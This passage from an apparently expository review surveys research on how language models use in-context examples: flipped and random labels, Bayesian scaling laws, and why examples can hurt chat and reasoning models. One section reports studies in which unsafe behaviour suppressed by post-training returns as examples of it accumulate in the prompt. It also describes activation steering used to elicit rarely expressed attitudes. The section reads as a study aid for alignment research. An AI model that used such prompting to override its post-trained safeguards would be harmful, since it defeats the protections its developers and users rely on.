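
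Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two ways of using examples. In *task recognition*, a model identifies a task it already knows and applies what it learned in pretraining. In *task learning*, it picks up a new rule that connects inputs to outputs. If a model only recognises tasks, the pairing of inputs x₁, …, xₖ with labels y₁, …, yₖ makes no difference to its answer y for a new input x:

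p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

Researchers separate the two by changing the labels in the examples.

| Labels in the examples | Label for "A joy from start to finish" | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | Existing knowledge and the pairing |
| Random | positive or negative, by chance | Existing knowledge only |
| Meaningless | foo | Mainly the pairing, because "foo" has no link with praise |
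| Flipped | negative | The pairing, which contradicts existing knowledge |

### Random and meaningless labels

The first large test suggested that models use in-context examples to recognize the task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 examples per prompt on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. In most of the settings they examined further, even examples with only wrong labels kept over 90% of the benefit of correctly labeled ones.

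Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences cut scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words cut them by 5 to 16 points when models predicted a label from an input, as is usual. So the examples helped mainly by showing what the inputs and possible answers looked like. MetaICL, a model with extra training on sets of worked examples, lost less than a point when the labels were random. Min and colleagues suggest that this training made it more likely to ignore which label went with which input, an early sign that later training can change how a model uses examples.

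Most of these models had no more than 13 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues tested three families of base models, the largest with 175 billion, on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy hardly changed as the models grew or received more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With correct labels, the larger models did better, so random labels lowered accuracy more as model size increased.

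Pan and colleagues then replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these at random for every prompt, because even "0" had a negative connotation for the models. More examples of this kind helped large models a lot but small models only a little. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with correct natural labels.

Pan and colleagues' experiment shows that large models use the pairing between examples and labels, which experiments with random labels had made seem almost irrelevant. But the models may not have learned a new rule. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) describes a simpler route, in which a model judges a new review as positive, finds an earlier positive review in the prompt and copies its label. The model learned to judge reviews in pretraining and uses the prompt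 only to look up the label. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call task learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

### Labels that contradict what a model has learned

Flipped labels are a harder test because the model has to act against the ordinary meaning of a word. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in the examples but scored the answers against the original labels. On a two-way task, accuracy well below 50% means that a model followed the examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, so the examples may have disrupted their usual answers without getting them to use the flipped labels.

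The study also compared Google's PaLM base models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after instruction tuning. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below chance. But when the labels were "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, with the largest gap, 9.6 points, in the smallest pair of models. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at using the pairing of inputs and labels when the labels were neutral, but less likely to follow it when it contradicted the labels' usual meanings.

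Flan-PaLM differs from a typical chat model in that it was tuned on standard language tasks with natural labels, some of them presented with examples. This could have strengthened the associations that flipped labels contradict. Text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, and it did follow flipped labels, but Wei and colleagues couldn't compare it with its base model because OpenAI hadn't disclosed which model that was.

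Newer tests disagree about whether small models can follow flipped labels at all. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that a few examples can't override the meaning of a label at this scale. On film reviews, the Llama 3.1 8B chat model scored 90.4% without examples, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so it followed the flipped rule about half the time. But the 47.4% could also be a midpoint in a gradual shift toward the flipped rule, since one flipped example lowered the model's score by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks and eight lowered it by more than 40.

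In one of Krishna Kumar's tests, examples with flipped labels even improved accuracy. The Llama model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, and it scored 40.6% without examples, 71.6% with flipped ones and 78.4% with correct ones. The examples probably gave the model useful information about the task or the form of the answer, which outweighed the harm from their wrong labels. A change in accuracy therefore combines the effects of recognition and learning, and one can raise accuracy while the other lowers it.

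*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including two with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that examples alone worked very poorly when the answers "yes" and "no" were swapped in a puzzle about following directions, and that fine-tuning worked much better. The task and the number of examples matter as well as model size.

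### Examples as evidence about the task

One account can explain both recognition and resistance to new labels. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that the parts of a document usually belong together. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. When a prompt contains examples, the model can infer their shared task in the same way.

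Let D be the examples so far, T a possible task and ρ(T) its prior. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the task afterwards, called the *posterior*:

p(T | D) = p(D | T) × ρ(T) / Σ p(D | T′) × ρ(T′)

The sum covers every candidate task T′. The model's prediction is an average over these tasks, weighted by these probabilities, just as it was an average over personas when the evidence was a system prompt.

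This account could explain the random-label results. The inputs and the set of labels make film-review classification much more probable than other tasks. If half the labels fit the normal rule and half fit the flipped one, they favour neither rule, so the model's response depends on its prior. When all the labels are flipped, each one is evidence for the flipped rule, so enough of them should outweigh the prior.

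Suppose only two patterns are possible, the one in the examples and the model's default, and each example is 5 times as likely under the demonstrated pattern as under the default. Each example then multiplies the odds of the demonstrated pattern by 5. With a prior of 1 in 100, the odds start at 1:99. After three examples they are 125:99, a probability of 56%. The table gives the probability of the demonstrated pattern for this prior and two others.

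| Examples | Prior 1 in 2 | Prior 1 in 100 | Prior 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 83% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 96% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 99% | 56% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 86% | 6% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 99% | 61% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Post-training makes the assistant's usual way of answering more probable, which lowers the prior probability of other patterns. If nothing else changes, a chat model should need more examples than its base version before it follows one of these other patterns. This prediction conflicts with the common claim that chat models are more sensitive to prompts. The prediction doesn't apply to examples that match the default, such as ordinary worked solutions to school mathematics problems, so it is compatible with the large gains that Munjal and colleagues measured for chat models on GSM8K.

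Post-training could also change how much each example counts. If each example were 25 times more likely under the demonstrated pattern, instead of 5 times, three examples would have the effect of six and would raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to 61%. Flan-PaLM's better results with "foo" and "bar" would be consistent with this. So a chat model can have a stronger default and still learn faster from examples that don't conflict with it.

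### A scaling law with a prior in it

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this account into a formula that researchers can fit to real models. It predicts the average probability that a model gives to the next item of the demonstrated kind after n examples:

p(n) = [ρ⁺ × (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ × (P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺ × (P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻ × (P⁻)^(Kn)]

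Here ρ⁺ is the prior of the demonstrated task and ρ⁻ is the prior of the alternatives. P⁺ is the probability of an item of the demonstrated kind if the model is doing the demonstrated task, and P⁻ is its probability if the model is doing something else. K is how efficiently the model learns from examples, so one example at K = 2 has the same effect as two at K = 1. The law assumes that all examples are equally informative, although real examples vary.

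The worked example corresponds to P⁺ = 0.5, P⁻ = 0.1, K = 1 and ρ⁺ = 0.01. With no examples, the formula gives the next item a probability of 0.104. After three examples it gives 0.323, even though the probability of the demonstrated task is already 56%. With many examples, the result approaches its upper limit of 0.5, the value of P⁺, so a model that is almost certain of the task can still do it badly.

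The separate terms matter when comparing base and chat models. If post-training changes only the priors, enough examples will bring a chat model to the same ceiling as its base version. If post-training lowers P⁺, it has damaged the skill itself, and more examples won't fully restore that skill.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models that they trained on artificial text, drawn in equal amounts from five random generators with different statistical patterns. The fitted law gave the five generators roughly equal priors, matching the equal mix of text. When they fitted the law to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest, its relative error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three formulas that weren't derived from Bayes' theorem.

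### Suppressed behavior that returns

They then used the small models to imitate how unwanted behaviour is suppressed. Fine-tuning on text from only one generator made the models favour that generator over the other four. Up to a point, fine-tuning mostly changed the priors and left the models' knowledge of the other generators intact, so in-context examples could bring back the suppressed patterns. With enough fine-tuning, the priors shifted abruptly and the models also became worse at those patterns. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the suppression held.

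Preference optimisation lowered the models' probabilities for text from all five generators, including the preferred one, and made every formula fit less well. A change in the priors therefore does not fully describe what post-training does, at least when developers use this method.

Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the law to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version had a lower prior for unsafe behavior, but as examples of the behavior accumulated, the inferred probability of the corresponding task approached its maximum in both versions. Post-training had made the behavior rare by default without removing the model's ability to pick it up again from context. They conclude that real instruction tuning changes only the prior, but that claim is too strong to rest on one pair of models, especially since heavier fine-tuning did damage the skill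 in their own small models.

A later test examined how suddenly such changes happen. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used five sets of yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a certain statement. Each set represented an attitude that the Llama 3.1 8B chat model rarely expresses by default, such as the view that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 examples of answers consistent with that attitude. The researchers also steered the model's activations towards or away from the attitude, and described the combined effect as

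log(odds of the demonstrated attitude) = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

The constant b represents the prior, m is the strength of the steering, and a is the effect of each unit of steering. N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of their evidence, and α is how quickly additional examples lose force. Setting m = 0, α = 0 and γ = log 5 gives the worked example above.

The probability followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then rapidly around 50%, and finally levelling off. Steering towards the attitude moved the whole curve left, so the model needed fewer examples, and steering away moved it right. This is what a change in the prior should do. For levels of steering left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula's constants had been fitted to other results from the same task and model, so this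 doesn't show that the formula could predict behavior on a new task.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the two alternatives are equally likely:

N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1/(1 − α))

Diminishing returns make a strong default much harder to overcome. Suppose α is 0.5 (an invented value), γ is still log 5 and there is no steering. Reaching even odds then takes about 8 examples instead of 3 for a prior of 1 in 100, and about 33 instead of 6 for a prior of 1 in 10,000. The worked example therefore probably understates how many examples a chat model needs to depart from its default.

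Bigelow and colleagues obtained similar results when they gave the model financial news with the sentiment labels rearranged. This supports reading Krishna Kumar's result as an unfinished change, since both studies used the same Llama chat model and eight examples may have been too few to complete it. But Bigelow and colleagues didn't run the base versions, so their study can't show that post-training caused the curve to shift.

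### Is in-context learning really Bayesian?

A good fit to Xie and colleagues' Bayesian theory doesn't establish that a model carries out Bayesian inference. As The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* points out, a Bayesian predictor may achieve the best possible accuracy, but another method could achieve it too. The article also cites Ferenc Huszár's criticism that the theory makes very strong assumptions about how the examples relate to the pretraining data.

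Arora and colleagues accept the general objection. On seven instruction-tuned models with up to 405 billion parameters, their law fitted about as well as the non-Bayesian formulas, and they claim only that a Bayesian reading is compatible with the behavior. The law's advantage is that its terms are interpretable, so researchers can ask whether training changed the prior or the skill. This is useful even if the network computes its answers in some other way, but in that case an estimated prior only summarizes behavior.

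Flipped labels pose another problem for the theory. If a model gives the flipped rule any prior probability, enough examples should eventually make it as accurate with that rule as with the normal one. But *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually still did significantly worse with flipped labels when the examples filled the available context. The theory could explain this if evidence accumulates slowly, or if P⁺ is lower because the models are worse at carrying out the flipped rule. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because it can fit many different curves with a suitable choice of constants.

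Coin flips allow a stricter test because the correct answer is known. A Bayesian observer who starts with no preference about the coin's bias and sees h heads in n flips gives the next flip a (h + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. After 75 heads in 100 flips, that is 74.5%. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly updated as a Bayesian observer would and that most errors came from poor priors. The flips also influenced the models' predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

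*BayesBench* (2026) reports less favourable results. The models it tested usually moved their estimates in the right direction over 100 flips, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 100%. A poor prior is unlikely to explain errors that persist after so much evidence, so the models also seem to update by the wrong amount.

The most direct challenge comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the next one. It could instead invent results for several more patients first and then make its prediction. The invented results contain no new information, so the prediction should be the same on average. In symbols, for results Z₁, Z₂, … whose order doesn't matter, every k should satisfy

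p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

This is the *martingale property*, which any Bayesian learner must have for such data. With yes-or-no data, most models roughly passed when they generated half as many results as they were given, but failed more often when they generated twice as many. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all but one model clearly failed even the shorter test.

Falck and colleagues note that any approximate method is more likely to make an error on a longer test, because a small chance of error at each step adds up. A 1% chance per step gives a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. They therefore concentrated on shorter sequences and removed outliers, but some models still failed.

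Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that such failures are a matter of degree. They measure how much predictive accuracy a model loses by departing from the Bayesian answer, as it does when the order of the examples affects its predictions. In their tests, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequencies, especially when there was little data. After one coin flip lands heads, for instance, the observed frequency of heads is 100%, while the Bayesian formula gives 67%. They defend the Bayesian account well as an approximation, but give up the claim that models follow Bayes' theorem exactly.

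Post-training might affect how good the approximation is. On the yes-or-no data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 base model, and Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason. On the bell-curve data, however, GPT-3.5 was the only model without a clear failure. The models also differed in ways other than instruction tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison whether post-training changes how a model weighs examples or mainly changes the default that the examples have to overcome.

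## Why examples can make a chat model worse

Even correct examples can lower a chat model's accuracy. In Cheng and Mastropaolo's Java tests, three worked solutions made one model far less accurate. A common explanation is *distribution shift*, which normally means that the data a model is used on differ from its training data. When people apply the term to in-context examples, they can mean any of three things, and each predicts harm in different cases.

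Examples may make a chat model worse because they make the prompt unfamiliar. If the model was post-trained only on single questions, a prompt with several solved problems before the real question is unusual for it. Even excellent examples should then hurt performance, and replacing them with gibberish should hurt at least as much, because gibberish is even less familiar. A model post-trained on prompts that include examples should not have this problem.

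Another possible explanation is that examples change the model's internal activations. Any added text does this, so it explains the harm only if the size of the change matters. If it does, models whose activations change more should lose more accuracy.

A third explanation is that the model imitates examples that are worse than what it writes unaided. It might copy their brevity, their layout or a crude method. In Bayesian terms, the examples make the demonstrated pattern probable, but the pattern is a poor one. If so, strong models should get worse the most, weak models should improve, and better examples should remove the harm.

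### Examples that mainly fix the format

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked solutions still help chat models with mathematics. It tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and box its final answer with a typesetting command.

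Models scored higher on GSM8K without examples than with them when they were graded on the answer they put in a box. The usual scoring program had made examples seem to help. It ignores the box and takes the last number in a reply as the answer, so a reply that boxes the right answer and then mentions another number can score zero. The examples ended with "So the answer is" and a number, which led models to end their replies with the answer, where the program looks for it.

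That comparison was uneven because they corrected only the scores without examples, but a further test supports their interpretation. When they replaced the questions and solutions in the examples with "xxx" but kept the closing phrase, the examples still raised scores under the old program. When they removed the phrase too, scores fell back to the level without examples. A similar mismatch might explain part of the large gain that Munjal and colleagues reported for a Llama chat model, but Cheng and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment.

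In their main tests, Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring for every prompt. They chose eight examples from each dataset's training problems by seven methods, including random choice and methods that favour similar, varied or complex problems. In most combinations of model and method, accuracy was no better than without examples, and sometimes it was worse. Varying the number of examples raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.2 points at best, while on MATH nearly every combination scored lower than it did without examples.

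The exceptions fit the imitation account. Examples clearly helped Llama 3.2 1B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B. These models may lack solution steps that the examples supply. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, though also small, did best without examples. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better as examples than the standard solutions, and six from Qwen2.5-Max raised Qwen2.5 72B's MATH score above what it got without examples.

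Shuffling the words in the examples, or replacing half or all of them with "XXX", hardly reduced accuracy in most settings. This is evidence against the unfamiliar-prompt explanation for these models, because a page of "XXX" is less like any post-training data than a worked solution is. It also limits how much imitation can explain, because a shuffled solution contains no method to copy.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore examples, partly because Qwen2.5 7B gave them little weight in its attention layers, but their own error counts suggest that "ignore" is too strong. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. Adding the examples therefore turned 92 wrong answers right and 91 right answers wrong, which together make up about 14% of the 1,319 problems. A small change in the prompt can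 change how a long solution develops, so this doesn't mean that the model learned anything from the examples.

### Good examples that hurt reasoning models

A *reasoning model* writes out a long attempt at a problem before answering, and its training usually relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The best-known warning against examples concerns one such model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format.

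The report gives no figures comparing R1's performance with and without examples. It gives a score of 92.2 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, with three examples in the prompt, but no score without them. Its description of the training offers some support for the unfamiliar-prompt account. An earlier version, R1-Zero, learned to reason from prompts that contained a short description of a conversation and a single question, with no examples, though R1 itself went through several more stages of training.

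Examples don't make results worse on every task. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had R1 sort Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. Its F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of its labels, was 78.3% without examples, 82.3% with five, 91.4% with thirty and 83.4% with fifty. The uneven rise makes the peak at thirty hard to trust, but R1 scored higher with every number of examples tested than with none. The boundary between two neighbouring levels is partly a convention, which a model can't work out by reasoning harder.

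Examples may hurt reasoning models at mathematics only because the standard ones were written for weaker models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this with examples that contained complete reasoning written by R1. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and placed them in the prompt with R1's solutions. They tested three Qwen3 models and two older Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

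Accuracy fell for all five models on both benchmarks, and more examples lowered it further. On AIME 2025, which has 30 competition problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three lowered it by 4 to 8%.

These declines count against the simplest version of the imitation account. R1's solutions were probably better than what the smaller models would have written, and the two R1-trained models had learned from text in this style. But they may have been unfamiliar with prompts that put long solutions to other problems before the question. The added length could also have done harm by itself, since Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer inputs reduced reasoning performance.

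Wang and colleagues propose a broader form of imitation. Their analysis splits the output into the reasoning z and the final answer y. With a question x and examples D,

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

The examples appear in both factors, so they can mislead the model both while it reasons and when it answers. The researchers describe two kinds of failure. The model may mistake a similar example for the same problem and copy its steps, or it may fail to identify the general method and apply it.

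Wang and colleagues illustrate copying with a weak case, because the step they treat as a misapplied shortcut is correct. The example problem split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18. The new problem required a number made of the same digits to be divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. A number divisible by 22 is also divisible by 11, so the difference between the two sums must be a multiple of 11. The digits total 36, so the difference is even. It also can't exceed 16, so it must be zero. The model may still have forgotten that the last digit has to be even, but the copied step didn't cause that error.

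Wang and colleagues' second case is more convincing, although it also looks like copying. The example listed pairs of neighbours that couldn't appear together. The new problem ruled out choosing three chairs in a row, but the model ruled out choosing any two adjacent chairs. They class this as a failure to transfer the method, yet the model had replaced the new problem's rule with one very like the example's. Two cases aren't enough to show how often either failure occurs.

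### Turning a worked solution into advice

Wang and colleagues let a model reason with an example in the prompt, then removed the example before the model wrote its final answer. The model was more accurate than when the example stayed in the prompt, but less accurate than with no example at all. This suggests that much of the harm happens during the reasoning. If raw solutions distract a model, a short description of the method they use might help instead.

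Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, has the model use the example less directly. The model first notes how the two questions differ. It then reads the example's solution and writes down which techniques should apply to the new problem. Finally, it solves the new problem using those notes but without seeing the example's solution. An extended version adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises its reasoning.

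With this method, examples raised accuracy instead of lowering it. However, the method uses more computation than generating a single answer, so the table includes methods that use extra computation without examples. The figures are the percentages of AIME 2025 problems answered correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Method | R1-trained Qwen 7B | R1-trained Qwen 14B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
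| One answer, no examples | 42.0 | 50.0 | 36.0 |
| Most common of 3 answers, no examples | 46.7 | 51.3 | 39.3 |
| Self-criticism, no examples | 45.3 | 56.7 | 34.7 |
| Insight-to-Solve | 48.0 | 54.0 | 41.3 |
| Insight-to-Solve with revision | 51.3 | 60.0 | 42.7 |
| Most common of 32 answers, no examples | 52.0 | 62.0 | 44.7 |

Insight-to-Solve beat a vote among three answers by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, and a vote among 32 beat the extended version for all three models. On GPQA Diamond, however, the extended version beat the 32-answer vote for two of the three. The extended version's scores are also slightly inflated, because Wang and colleagues report results from whichever number of revision rounds worked best for each model and benchmark. The examples seem to have helped, but much of the gain could come from letting the model work longer.

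OpenAI's models also improved. On AIME, GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48%, while the reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points. These results show that examples don't have to be harmful, but they don't explain why raw examples do harm. The final step removes two possible causes at once, copying and the unusual arrangement of the prompt. Comparing similar and unrelated examples of equal length would help separate them. Copying should be worse when the problems look alike, while an unfamiliar arrangement should do harm in either case.

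### Measuring how far examples move a model

The displaced-activations account is easier to test directly. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, gave 12 open models two classification tasks in Ukrainian. One was to assign 204 news texts to seven topics, and the other was to predict which of seven outcomes 196 court cases had. Let h₀ be the activations at the point where the model is about to give its answer without examples, and h₁ the activations at the same point with examples. The displacement is

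shift = 1 − cos(h₀, h₁)

A shift of zero means that the examples haven't changed the direction of the activations at all.

Examples also make a prompt five to eight times as long, and length alone may change the activations. Ovcharov therefore replaced the examples with random text of the same length, measured the shift again, and subtracted it:

content shift = shift with examples − shift with random text

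Two models produced invalid answers, which left ten with usable accuracy scores. The table gives their results on the news task.

| Model | Accuracy, no examples → examples | Shift with examples | Shift with random text | Content shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 33.3 → 56.9 | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9 → 54.4 | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| Falcon3 7B | 28.9 → 58.3 | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 |
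| Qwen3 8B | 35.8 → 73.0 | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 |
| Nemotron 8B | 51.0 → 77.0 | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.4 → 58.3 | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.0 → 75.0 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.8 → 72.5 | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 → 59.3 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3 → 55.9 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 |

Ovcharov reports almost no relationship between a model's total shift and its change in accuracy (r = 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1), whereas models with larger shifts should have gained less if displacement caused harm. Models with a larger content shift, meaning they moved more in response to what the examples contained, tended to gain more accuracy (ρ = 0.65, p = 0.043). The relationship was similar on the court cases but not statistically significant (ρ = 0.59, p = 0.074).

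The contrast between the two kinds of shift is less clear than it appears from these figures, because r measures the correlation between the values themselves and ρ compares only their rank order. When both are calculated from the table, the correlations between values are nearly the same, at 0.37 for the total shift and 0.42 for the content shift. The rank correlations are 0.42 and about 0.65. Ovcharov also writes that leaving out Granite lowers the content correlation from 0.65 to 0.50, but recalculating it from the table gives 0.86. Leaving out Llama, the only model that got worse at the news task, does lower it to about 0.51.

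The paper also overstates the effect of length. Its abstract attributes 40 to 79% of the shift to length, but dividing the random-text shift by the total shift gives 11 to 79% across the 12 models, with a median of about 22%. Only three models are above 40%. For most of the 12, the content of the examples accounts for more of the shift than length does. Ovcharov's random-text control is still useful, because it shows that Llama's large total shift came mostly from something other than the content.

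The paper is also wrong that the two models with losses have the two lowest content shifts. Llama's is the lowest of the ten, but Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 32B have lower content shifts than Qwen3 14B, and both improved on both tasks. The losses are tiny. With examples, Llama answered five fewer news items and two fewer court cases correctly, and Qwen3 14B lost a single court case. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the study mostly tests what predicts how much examples help.

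Examples may help simply by showing a model what kind of answer is expected. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without examples, less than half the score expected from random guessing among seven topics. It was probably giving answers in the wrong form, which the examples corrected. The three Qwen3 models scored between 35.8% and 57.8% without examples, and between 72.5% and 75.0% with them. Models whose answers are initially further from the expected kind have more room to improve, and their activations may also have to change more.

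To try to show that the examples caused Llama's drop in accuracy, Ovcharov set the final token's attention to them to zero. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% without examples. That is seven more correct answers than with the examples and two more than without them. The test used one model, which Ovcharov had compressed to four bits per weight. It also didn't remove the examples' influence completely, because the question's tokens could still take in information from them and pass it on.

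The share of attention that a model gave to the examples did not correlate with how much it benefited from them (r = 0.02). This weakens Cheng and colleagues' argument that low attention shows a model is ignoring its examples.

Even allowing for its errors, the study doesn't support the idea that more displacement means more harm. It doesn't rule the idea out either, because a correlation of 0.20 among ten models is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.7. Cosine shift also measures only distance, so it doesn't distinguish a move towards the right answer from a move away from it. The study provides little information about reasoning models, for which the evidence of harm is strongest, because the one R1-trained model was among the two with invalid answers and Ovcharov had switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning.

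### When examples are still worth including

Imitation has the most support of the three explanations, if it includes borrowing from a different problem as well as copying poor work. It explains the changes in format, the gains in weaker models and the better results with better solutions. An unfamiliar prompt may add to the harm in reasoning models trained on single questions, but the experiments don't separate this effect from the effects of length and copying. They also don't include the frontier models of 2026, which may handle examples differently.

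Developers' advice has changed along with the models. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted OpenAI's guidance for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, which recommended trying a prompt without examples first, adding a few for more complex output requirements, and making sure they closely matched the instructions. This surprised Willison, who considered examples the most powerful prompting technique he knew. A general help page from OpenAI similarly recommends starting without examples, then adding them, then fine-tuning.

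OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a newer guide that uses GPT-5.5 as its default model, recommends giving a diverse set of examples, usually in the developer message. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* classes GPT-5.5 as a reasoning model, so the company no longer reserves examples for other kinds of model. The sample prompt in *Prompt engineering* labels product reviews as positive, negative or neutral, and its examples mostly show how to apply those labels.

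Anthropic has become a little more cautious about how many examples to use. An older page, *Multishot prompting*, asked for three to five and added "More examples = better performance". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models that always reason before difficult answers, recommends a few well-crafted examples and calls them a reliable way to control format, tone and structure. It also warns that they should vary enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. These guides present no experiments to support their advice.

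The advice and the experiments are consistent if examples are most useful for information that the model can't supply itself, such as the required layout, the boundary between two labels or a house style. Examples can also show a weak model how to solve a problem. A strong model that can already solve it has less to learn from them and may copy the wrong step. This isn't a firm rule outside mathematics and text classification. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that examples and step-by-step prompting helped some models and made others less accurate on questions about images of materials. Developers therefore have to test each prompt with and without examples, and check that the scoring program isn't giving higher scores just for a familiar format.

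## How these effects differ from recalling a stored answer

Examples, roles and rules can all change a model's answer without supplying it. When a chat model names Lima as the capital of Peru, the fact comes from its weights, which researchers call *parametric recall*. The prompt can still change the model's mode, meaning its task (giving a capital or a currency), format (one word or a paragraph) or persona (an assistant or a pirate). The distinction matters in practice because a clearer prompt can't supply a fact the model lacks, and a model that has misread the task can still answer wrongly however much it knows.

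### Reading a fact out of the weights

A factual question has a subject (Peru) and a relation (capital of). *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) summarises a three-step account of recall that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023. The model first adds related attributes to its representation of the subject, so the activations at "Peru" carry information about Lima, Spanish and the Andes. It also passes the relation to the last token, where the answer will start. Attention layers then extract the attribute that fits the relation. On this account, a prompt can change which attribute the model extracts without changing what its weights contain about Peru.

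Researchers locate facts with *causal patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model has to label each one true or false. The procedure has three steps:

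1. Run the model on the true statement and save its activations at every layer and token.
2. Do the same with the false statement.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the activations at one layer and token with those from the true statement.

After each replacement, the researchers calculate

M = log [ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ]

Suppose the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 0.1 and "FALSE" 0.9 for the statement about Seattle, so that M is −2.2. If replacing the activations at "Seattle" changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, M rises to 1.4, and the replaced activations must have carried information about which country the city is in. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the fact appears in the activations, but doesn't identify which weights hold it.

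### What post-training leaves in place

Du and colleagues made such maps for the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and for versions with supervised fine-tuning only. The subjects of the statements included cities, number comparisons and Spanish translations. Each prompt began with four labelled examples so that even the base models would answer "TRUE" or "FALSE".

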